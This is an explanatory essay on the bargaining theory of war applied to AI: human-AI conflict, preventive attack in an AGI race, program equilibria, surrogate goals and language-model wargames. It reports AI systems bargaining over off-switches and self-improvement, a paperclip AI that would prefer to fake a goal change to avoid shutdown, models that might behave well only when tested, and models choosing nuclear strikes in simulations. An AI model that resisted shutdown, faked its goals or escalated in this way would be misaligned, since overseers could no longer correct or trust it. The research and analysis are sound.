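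A can't learn whether B would fight by asking, because every B would say yes to get a smaller demand. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Costly signals, such as mobilising an army, are more convincing because a bluffer is less willing to send them. But Fearon points out that they often convince because they create a real risk of war.

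An AI agent that negotiates for a firm or a government has the same reason to exaggerate as a human negotiator. The main difference is that another party might be able to inspect the agent's code.

### Power that is about to shift

Powell doubts that private information explains the longest wars. After a few years of fighting, both sides in a civil war usually know each other's strength fairly well, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Private information also doesn't fully explain the Second World War, because better information moved Britain toward war. Britain made concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and went to war after it had become fairly sure that he wanted more than it would give.

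His alternative is the commitment problem, which also prevents cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B face two periods, with a new prize worth 1 in each. A would win a war today with probability 0.8, but B is growing stronger, so tomorrow A's chance will be 0.2. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and whoever wins a war today takes both prizes.

If A fights today, it gets 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 on average. If it keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole prize today, which is worth 1. Tomorrow's bargaining range will run from 0.1 to 0.3, so A can expect at most another 0.3. Peace is worth at most 1.3 to A, so A attacks, even though both sides agree on all the facts and neither wishes the other harm.

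A better deal does exist. If A took all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's, it would get 1.6. B would get 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it can expect from a war today. But B could get 0.7 by fighting tomorrow, so it would then have no reason to settle for 0.4. A therefore cannot rely on B's promise of the 0.6, even if B is sincere when it makes the promise.

Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, what B can get by fighting rises from 0.3 today to 0.7 tomorrow, a shift of 0.4, while the surplus is only 0.2. If A's chance of winning fell no lower than 0.4, the shift would be at most 0.2 and a peaceful deal would be possible. A deal would also be possible if war cost each side 0.3, because fighting today would bring A 1.3, while peace could bring it up to 1.5.

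Fearon explains that the declining side in such a war fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is strong, even if it does not expect an invasion. The rising side may therefore gain by giving away some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did something similar after a conquest by letting their rivals make compensating gains.

A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and fighting loses each side the equivalent of 0.1 of what they are disputing. A will hold back only if it gets a share of at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.55, so no split satisfies both. Repeated dealings do not help, because a side that holds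 back and is attacked may not survive to retaliate.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same military technology before July 1914. But the advantage narrows the range of deals that will hold, which makes every other difficulty worse. This matters for cyberattacks, where an attacker may depend on a flaw that the victim would repair if it knew about it.

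### War between humans and AI systems

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. They would not need their own state, since a civil war would also count. The AI side could be a single system or many copies of one.

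Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree about their odds of winning a war against each other. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a probability of winning a war. No war of this kind has ever been fought, biological weapons may have no effect on software, and developers have little insight into how their systems will pursue a goal. He concedes that both sides could find the odds equally hard to judge and still agree on them. But he expects AI systems and people to interpret evidence differently, and he thinks many people will assume that AI systems can only be docile.

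Such overconfidence would leave little room for a deal. If each side would use up the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize in fighting, humans who felt certain of victory would offer the machines at most 0.1. Machines that gave themselves even a one in four chance of winning would want at least 0.15.

Goldstein also expects rapid shifts in power. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may increasingly improve themselves. Humans would then be in A's position, with a reason to attack before they became too weak to win, and AI systems that foresaw this might attack first.

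Some disputes would be over sources of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, while winning the right to improve itself makes it stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would shift some power to the AI.

Powell's analysis of disputes over strategic territory gives a little more hope. He finds that war is certain only if a concession makes the other side's chance of winning jump by at least *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. Humans and machines could therefore, in principle, agree on a series of small improvements. The danger would be an improvement that turned out much larger than either side expected.

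Once a war has begun, each side still has to decide how far to take it. Goldstein illustrates this choice with a simple game. The table shows one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Own choice | The other side limits its attacks | The other side wages total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit attacks** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Wage total war** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each side does best by matching what the other does. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies settle on shared limits through focal points, which are conspicuous lines that each expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits are more stable if each side can retaliate in kind. Goldstein worries that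 AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return for the AI systems sparing theirs, and that AI data centres may be inside human cities.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives a similar account of how such a war starts. In its game, humans choose whether to trust an AI system or try to shut it down, and the system chooses whether to cooperate or fight. The game has a peaceful equilibrium and one in which each side attacks because it expects to be attacked. Fearon thinks two parties should be able to resolve a pure coordination problem like this by talking. That is reasonable if both prefer mutual restraint, but a machine that planned to attack would also promise to cooperate.

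Goldstein proposes remedies for the causes of conflict he identifies. He suggests testing AI systems for abilities that matter in war and studying how they make decisions, to reduce disagreement about the odds of winning. He would cap the growth of their capabilities to prevent sudden shifts in power. He also suggests separating civilian from military AI, or even giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, to supply the missing focal points. Finally, he proposes trading with AI systems, supported by rights to own property and make contracts, and giving them a place in democratic institutions.

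Better measurement is useful whatever goals AI systems have. The other remedies are harder to combine. Giving AI systems territory and property would make them stronger, which adds to the shift in power that the cap is meant to prevent, and they might fight over the cap itself. Goldstein also wants AI systems to analyse data as humans do, so that the two sides agree about the odds, but he suggests making the systems think very differently from one another, so that they find it harder to unite. It would be difficult to build systems that meet both aims.

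### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein restricts his argument to human-level power because a much stronger party would lose very little by fighting. He compares such a party to people who step on ant-hills. This seriously limits the argument, since many people who worry about advanced AI have much stronger systems in mind.

The model still predicts a deal in that case, but a bad one for humans. Suppose the machines would win a war with probability 0.99 and lose 0.001 of the prize's value by fighting. They would refuse any share below 0.989. Both sides would do better with a deal than with a war, but humans would get at most about 1% of the prize. The machines would save only a thousandth of the prize by not fighting, so they would do better to fight if negotiating with humans and checking that they kept their word used up more than that.

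Powell describes a related problem in which peace is possible but expensive. A state can deter an attack by keeping up its forces every year, or it can try to remove the threat for good. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. A party that spends 0.02 a year guarding against a rival spends as much in five years as it would on a single war that costs 0.1, so if it is nearly certain to win, it has a reason to fight now.

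Bargaining therefore protects humans best while they can still seriously damage the other side. Against a much stronger machine, their safety would depend mainly on the machine's goals and whether it gave any weight to human interests.

### States that own AI

AI may also affect wars between states. In *The More Dismal Science*, a paper on military automation, Jon Lindsay (2024) points out that AI can change every part of the bargaining model: each side's power, demands and uncertainty, and the costs of war. He concludes that the overall effect on war is ambiguous.

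Replacing soldiers with machines lowers the human cost of fighting, and if both sides do it, the range of peaceful deals shrinks. If automation reduces each side's cost from 0.1 to 0.03 and *p* is 0.6, the range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.57–0.63. A much smaller disagreement about who would win is then enough to cause war. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.65 and B puts A's chance at 0.58, they could have reached a deal at the old costs but cannot at the new ones. Automation could therefore cause more wars even if it makes each one less deadly.

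Lindsay does not expect automation to keep losses in war low, however. In Ukraine, drones have further tested both sides' endurance in a war of attrition. AI can also destroy enemy forces more efficiently, and a country that expects heavy losses has more reason to compromise. A country that sends machines to fight does not show that it is willing to suffer for its aims, so its enemy may doubt its resolve and attack its civilians to test it. Lindsay cites evidence that militants attacked by drones tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians.

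Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Many planned military uses of AI depend on surprise, so a government cannot reveal them in a negotiation without giving the other side time to prepare. Japan faced the same difficulty in 1904, before its surprise attack on the Russian fleet. Lindsay observes that if AI makes a country stronger without making its strength visible, miscalculation becomes more likely.

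AI might also help states reach agreement. A trusted machine mediator could receive both sides' military secrets, estimate the odds and announce only the result. In the earlier example, where A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put A's chance at 0.5, an agreed estimate of 0.6 would restore a bargaining range from 0.5 to 0.7. Each side would want to exaggerate its strength, so the mediator would need a way to check the figures it received. Automated monitoring could also make it easier to check whether a rival was keeping to a treaty. But it might reveal that the rival was about to leap ahead, which could give the weaker side a reason to attack at once.

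### Preventive war in an AI race

A race to build AGI would resemble the two-period example if the winner could expect overwhelming military power. The country falling behind, like A, would have a reason to strike before its rival finished, and the rival could not easily promise to be gentle afterwards.

Whether A attacks depends on how likely it thinks the threat is. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *s* that its chance of winning will fall to 0.2 tomorrow, and that otherwise it will stay at 0.8. If it stays at 0.8, A can hope for up to 0.9 of tomorrow's prize. Averaged over both cases, the best peace available is worth 1.9 − 0.6*s* to A, while war today is still worth 1.5. A is sure to attack only if *s* is more than two thirds.

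*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Zachary Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of the variables that affect the risk of such an attack. The research organisation RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI summarises its conclusion as that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

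*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that states would attack. First, policymakers have no experience of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Second, the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons make war more harmful to both sides, which makes a deal possible even when power is shifting.

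According to the paper, this is not fully reassuring. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving at an explosive rate. The disbelief that now makes an attack less likely could also disappear quickly after a striking demonstration.

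Nuclear weapons may deter an attack without slowing the race itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

V\* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

where π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails, and I is a cost that the attacker bears either way. If π is one half and I is 1, raising D from 10 to 100 raises the threshold from 12 to 102. In the paper's model of the AI race, the threshold for deploying AGI first does not depend on D at all. A country that waits does not make a catastrophe less likely, because its rival may cause one anyway, so even a terrible danger gives it no reason to hold back.

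This result depends heavily on assuming that waiting achieves nothing. If one country's restraint lowers the risk, for example because its rival then has less reason to hurry, the danger gives both a reason to slow down. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root (2026) finds that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control to his models of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

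*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also argues that cooperation is in both countries' interest. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which is also when the risk of war is highest. The difficulty is again commitment. According to the paper, no realistic promise between states is likely to change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is more hopeful. It asks how the United States could credibly promise its rivals not to abuse such an advantage. If the rivals were confident that the United States would gain the advantage and abuse it, a credible promise would be hard to make and might require technical breakthroughs. If they were unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, modest reassurance might be enough to keep their fear below the level at which they would attack. The two-period example supports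 this reasoning, since peace only requires A to think disaster is less than two thirds likely, provided that B offers it good terms in the meantime.

Other strategists would rather rely on threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*). According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the former US national security official Jacob Stokes considers cyberattacks, physical sabotage and, as the most dangerous option, missile strikes on data centres in a report on what to do in case China reaches AGI first.

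In *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called this kind of talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned of war between two nuclear powers. The exchange shows that strategists treat preventive attack as a serious option, but it is weak evidence that a government would order one. Stokes himself acknowledged the danger of escalation.

Resilience could reduce the danger without threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends it together with mutual restraint and assurance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead in the race. Powell's condition suggests why this might work. If A knows it could hold out after B's breakthrough, it expects to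 lose less power and has less reason to attack now.

### What better judgement could prevent

Greater intelligence could remove errors in judging military strength, an important cause of war. Fearon suggests that such errors may explain more disagreements about strength than secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, a rational leader whose opponent refused to back down would conclude that the opponent was probably stronger than he had thought. Fearon knows of no clear case in which a leader reasoned this way during a crisis. A machine that did, and that did not believe its own side's propaganda, might avoid wars that humans would fight.

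A very capable agent would still have secrets and good reasons to keep them. If two such agents rely on surprise, both gain by bluffing, and each knows the other has the same incentive. They may be able to hide more than human armies can, because a new AI capability is harder to see from outside than a column of tanks.

Intelligence does least to prevent conflict when power is shifting. In the two-period example, A makes no mistake, so better judgement would not change its choice, just as it would not in the prisoner's dilemma. To keep the peace, A needs a reason to believe B's promise about the second period's prize. Rapid progress in AI would also make shifts in power larger and more frequent.

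## How machines might bargain better than humans

In the two-period example, A cannot rely on B's promise because B will be free to break it tomorrow. Human leaders have few ways to give up that freedom, but a computer program may have more, since another party can read its code and work out in advance what it will do. The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis builds on this possibility. It is the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems would be extremely good at cooperating with one another.

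The hypothesis is about bargaining skill, so it could hold even for entirely selfish machines. Testing it requires identifying which obstacles to a deal such machines could remove. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton traces costly conflict between rational agents to three main causes. The first two, private information and the inability to commit to a settlement, come from Fearon. The third is miscoordination, in which each agent acts on a reasonable guess about the other and the guesses turn out wrong. Clifton argues that these causes cover all but a few implausible cases. Agents that enjoy harming others need separate treatment, because conflict may not be costly to them.

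### Promises that a rival can read

The two agents from the earlier example, which share a computer for one night, get 3 each if both hold back but only 1 each if both grab. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that cooperation can be stable, even if the agents meet only once, when each agent hands in a program to choose for it and each program receives the other's source code before choosing. Stable here means that the two programs form a program equilibrium, in which neither agent could do better by handing in a different program.

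DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give his solution, which takes one line of code. In terms of the shared computer, the program holds back if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise grabs. If B hands in this program, A's options look like this:

| A's program | What B's program does | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same matching program | Holds back | 3 |
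| Always grab | Grabs | 1 |
| Always hold back | Grabs | 0 |

If A hands in any program that differs from B's, B grabs and A gets at most 1. A therefore does best to hand in the matching program, and so does B. Neither agent needs to like or trust the other. In the original game, A could grab without affecting B's choice, but here deciding to grab changes A's code, and B's program responds to that change.

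Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If B hands in a program that always grabs, A can do no better than grab too, so a pair of such programs is also an equilibrium.

Exact matching is also fragile. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the matching program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with its own clique. If two programmers wrote the same rule but named one variable differently, their programs would not cooperate. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would have to think of every partner in advance. Matching would be easy for copies of a single AI model, but not for rival firms' systems.

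### Programs that work out what a partner will do

A more flexible program could run the other program and copy its choice. Two such programs would never finish, because each would run the other, which would run the first again, and so on. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a fix by Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in game theory. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. If ε is 5%, a chain of simulations between two such programs contains 20 programs on average before one cooperates outright, and every program in the chain then copies that choice. This makes the program slightly exploitable. A program that always grabs would collect 5 in the 5% of cases where its partner cooperates outright, which would raise its average earnings from 1 to 1.2, still far below the 3 it could earn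 by cooperating.

The repair works poorly with more than two players. Each program must then simulate several others, each of which simulates several more, and new simulations can start faster than existing ones finish. DiGiovanni and Clifton developed a version that finishes even with more players.

Barasz and colleagues use logical proof instead of simulation. Their FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". A proof of it would make both cooperate, which would make it true. The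 system can prove this conditional from the code of the two programs, so it can also prove that both cooperate, and each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that they don't need unlimited time either. Both defect if they can check only very short proofs, but both cooperate once the limit on proof length is high enough.

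Barasz and colleagues fault FairBot for cooperating with a program that cooperates with everyone. They prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and never with a partner that defects against it, but it exploits the unconditional cooperator. This counts against the idea that skilled bargainers would be gentle, because PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that would not let themselves be exploited.

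### Language models that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play games in which players can read each other's code. They first gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced nearly every name in the code with random text. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict. For short programs, reading a partner's code is therefore no longer the main obstacle to playing these games.

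The researchers then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each pair, both agents wrote ten programs, one after another, and could study the opponent's previous program before writing the next. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which taking the other player's coins hurts that player.

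The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately when exploited. But when the researchers calculated which type would spread if higher scores led to more copies, the agents that simply maximised their score displaced both other types in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix.

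The experiment is weak evidence for program equilibrium in particular. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple reciprocity, such as cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. People can do that without reading anyone's code, as long as they expect to meet again. The experiment also assumed perfect transparency, because the researchers gave each side the other's real code.

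### Proving strength without exposing a weakness

When private information is the obstacle to a deal, we might expect a party that could prove its strength to do so. Often the possibility of proof is enough to overcome the obstacle, because others treat silence as a sign of weakness. The exception is information that is dangerous to share, such as Japan's war plans in 1904.

DiGiovanni and Clifton analyse a case in which inspectors who assess a country's army would also discover its weak point. Suppose country B is stronger than country A believes, A has only a 0.4 probability of winning a war, and fighting costs each side 0.1. War is worth 0.5 to B. If A knew B's strength, the two could agree to give B 0.6 and A 0.4, which is better than war for both. But if a sneak attack on the weak point would cost B 0.2, an inspection followed by an attack would leave B with only 0.4. That is less than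 B expects from war, so B keeps the inspectors out, and the countries may fight.

In their solution, each side hands in a program that discloses that side's secrets only if the other side's program will use them solely to reach an agreed kind of deal. B's program would open the army to inspection only after confirming that A's program will accept the resulting split and not exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could get if the others punished it, including every outcome that wastes nothing. They describe this as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack the necessary abilities.

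Clifton suggests another way to limit disclosure. Each agent could copy itself, and the copies could inspect each other and report back only the facts needed to reach a deal. Human negotiators cannot do this, because a diplomat who has seen the other side's secrets will remember them.

### Changing and merging goals

An agent might also become trustworthy by changing what it wants. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that wants only to make paperclips and whose programmers are considering switching it off. A promise to care about the programmers would not be credible, since the AI would have no reason to keep its promise once it was safe. So the AI rewrites its goals to give half the weight to what the programmers want.

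Agreeing to change its goals can serve an AI's original goal. An AI that would make 100 paperclips if left running, but has a 90% chance of being switched off, expects to make ten. If changing its goals removes that danger and halves its output, it expects to make 50. Giving up half of the goal therefore serves it better in this case, even though Bostrom lists keeping one's present goals as an instrumental goal.

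Miller and colleagues set out three conditions for such a change in an agent's goals. The agent must expect to do better by its old goals, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least partly. The paperclip AI would prefer to fake the change and is honest only because it thinks the programmers would probably catch it. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would not meet the second condition. Self-modification therefore gives humans little protection against a machine they can neither inspect nor stop. Omohundro pointed out that it can also make an agent more dangerous, because the agent might give itself a real desire for revenge to deter attacks.

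Two agents could go further and merge their goals by building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". It could solve the two-period problem, in which A would accept 1.6 of the two prizes but could not trust B to hand over tomorrow's share. If both gave up their forces to a successor that assigned 80% of the total to A's goals and 20% to B's, A would get 1.6 and B 0.4. Both would do better than by fighting today, and B would have no army with which to demand more tomorrow. Each side would first have to check that the other had not kept a spare copy of itself or a hidden reserve.

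### When each side wants a different deal

Two parties that can commit to a deal may still disagree about which deal to choose. If any split that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war, A will want to commit to 0.7 and B to 0.5. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to help without resolving this disagreement. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, and a safe one does so however the parties would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, introduced the idea for parties that send representatives to negotiate for them.

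*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. They agree to name their moves first and let a binding contract translate those into the moves they actually play. The table shows player A's payoff first.

| Moves | Ordinary game | Under the contract |
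|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the right-hand column is half the original plus 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and we can expect both to play the same way. The extra value comes partly from having B concede outright, a move that gives A 8 and B 0 and that B would never choose freely. If A dares and B swerves, for instance, B concedes and A pays B 3. If both dare, a random draw makes them collide with a probability of five in twelve and swerve otherwise. The contract makes a clash much less harmful, though no less likely.

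A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves a market. Bob can tell his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success.

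Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in sales, and his agent refuses to give in three times out of ten. Without the surrogate goal, carrying out threats costs Bob $300 and Alice $30 on average per threat. With it, Alice threatens to burn her own money instead, and Bob loses nothing if she does. Bob's agent could make Alice prefer this kind of threat by treating the burning of $95 as seriously as $100 of advertisements, which would lower her average loss to $28.50. Bob would still give in and leave the market seven times out of ten, so the surrogate goal doesn't protect him from extortion.

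Another version is simulated conflict. The parties bargain as usual, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour its result. If A would win with a probability of 0.6 and a real war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, the simulation gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 on average, instead of the 0.5 and 0.3 they would get from a real war. This is close to Powell's lottery, except that machines able to bind themselves could ensure that the loser accepts the result. They would still need to give the simulation honest information about their forces.

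### Conditions for a safe improvement

A safe improvement leaves everyone better off if everyone adopts it and bargains as before, but some parties may not want to adopt it. In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, lists several reasons for refusing. If failed bargaining becomes less harmful, the other side may demand more, much as an insured driver may take less care. Some parties may refuse to join and bargain harder against those who do. The parties may also insist on different improvements, which would bring back the original disagreement.

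The agenda discusses two tests for the first of these problems. An agent passes the first, participation independence, if it makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins. It passes the stricter test, foreknowledge independence, if it would also have made those demands had it known beforehand that the other side would not join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% had it known the others would not join, passes the first test and fails the second. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter test is necessary.

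*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that renegotiate after making incompatible demands. According to the agenda, the paper shows that agents can each prefer to use such programs under certain assumptions. The agents must commit independently and must not expect those who refuse to use them to punish those who do. Each must also be able to verify what the other's program would have done in response to a different program. These assumptions are demanding, and the Center plans to study whether agents can do without some of them.

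Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues have tested whether an AI agent can adopt a surrogate goal at all. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money, and compared how often language models gave in to each. Training GPT-3.5 on examples worked best, while just telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked badly. Another method did almost as well as training. The model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into an ordinary threat, and then answered the translation in a new conversation that didn't include the original.

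The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained model. These were older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. More importantly, the threats came from a fixed script, so the experiment shows that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, but not that a real opponent would believe this and switch to the harmless kind.

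### Whether the code on show is the code that runs

All these schemes require each side to know what the other's program will do. An agent could show a peaceful program and run a different one, or run the peaceful program while another copy of the agent prepares an attack elsewhere. Both sides could run their programs on a server that a trusted third party controls, but this only helps if the server also controls whatever they are fighting over. A program on such a server could divide digital money itself, but to divide an oil field, somebody would still have to withdraw the troops.

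The programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment were short pieces of ordinary code, but the language models that wrote them are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Nobody can reliably predict from these numbers what a model will do in a new situation. An opponent could test a copy of the model many times, but the copy might recognise the test and behave well. One way around this is to have a neural network write a short, readable program and give that program sole control over the decision.

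More capable machines might get better at inspecting each other, but also at hiding information. Clifton adds that inspection may have fundamental limits, because the only way to find out how willing a very complex system is to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of what it would do in many situations.

### Racing to commit

AI systems that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Suppose two systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, and neither can check what the other has done until later. If only one demands 60%, it gets 0.6. If both do, they fight and get 0.2 each. Demanding 40% guarantees 0.4. A system therefore does better on average by locking in the larger demand if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to do the same. Both could reasonably think so, and they would then end up in a fight that neither can call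 off.

An escape clause may not help, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. If one system promised to drop its demand whenever the other's was incompatible, the other would have an incentive to demand more. Better inspection does not necessarily help either. The Center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive. Clifton likewise warns that a modest increase in the ability to commit could make conflict worse overall, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would solve the problems of information and trust. He suggests that systems could agree to bargain again if their commitments clash, though the same clash could recur in the new round.

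None of these tools removes a desire to do harm. If Alice enjoyed Bob's losses, or gained customers from them, burning her own money would be a poor substitute for the advertisements. Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish an opponent forever than accept less than their preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences would fight even if they knew each other's code perfectly. He thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder forms of spite or a taste for risk would still narrow the bargaining range.

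Developers might also rule out good solutions by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. The rule is sensible, but it would stop the AI from ever adopting a surrogate goal if a war killed the humans who could approve the change. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, though it is far from certain. Early systems might make crude commitments before anyone has thought of something better.

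Whether AI systems bargain better than humans depends heavily on which abilities they gain first. In a race, an AI that stopped to build a more transparent successor might fall dangerously behind one that did not. Clifton also thinks AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design successors or inspect their opponents. During that period, they might be little better than humans at proving their strength or keeping their promises.

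## Language models in simulated military crises

A language model in a crisis today has to interpret signals, estimate how determined the other side is and decide how far to escalate, as human leaders do, because it cannot read the other side's code or merge goals with it. Researchers study how models handle this in wargames, strategy games that simulate an armed conflict.

### The first experiments

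In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight AI agents each run an imaginary country and interact for 14 simulated days. In each run of the simulation, all eight agents used the same language model. Each day, an agent could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. A separate language model described the consequences. The researchers did not tell the agents that they were in a simulation.

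Each country's daily escalation score was the sum of the points for its actions. An action that reduced tension counted −2, a show of force 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. All five models had positive average scores after the first day, even in a neutral scenario where no country had attacked another. No model's score fell significantly over the two weeks, and all five models built up their countries' armed forces.

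A country can have a positive score without using violence, however. For example, a country that takes one step to reduce tension and makes one show of force scores 2. In the neutral scenario, OpenAI's GPT-4 took no violent actions in ten runs, and Anthropic's Claude 2.0 took almost none. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. The reason GPT-3.5 generated for one of these strikes follows the logic of preventive war in the bargaining model: a full nuclear attack would remove the threat from a neighbour that had just acquired nuclear weapons.

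The fifth model was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear strikes, one of which came with the explanation, "We have it! Let's use it." The later training seems to matter a great deal. But the base model is also bad at following instructions, and random choice would select any given one of the 27 actions about 4% of the time, so some of the strikes may reflect randomness more than aggression. In 2025, Xu and colleagues obtained results similar to Rivera's with 12 newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

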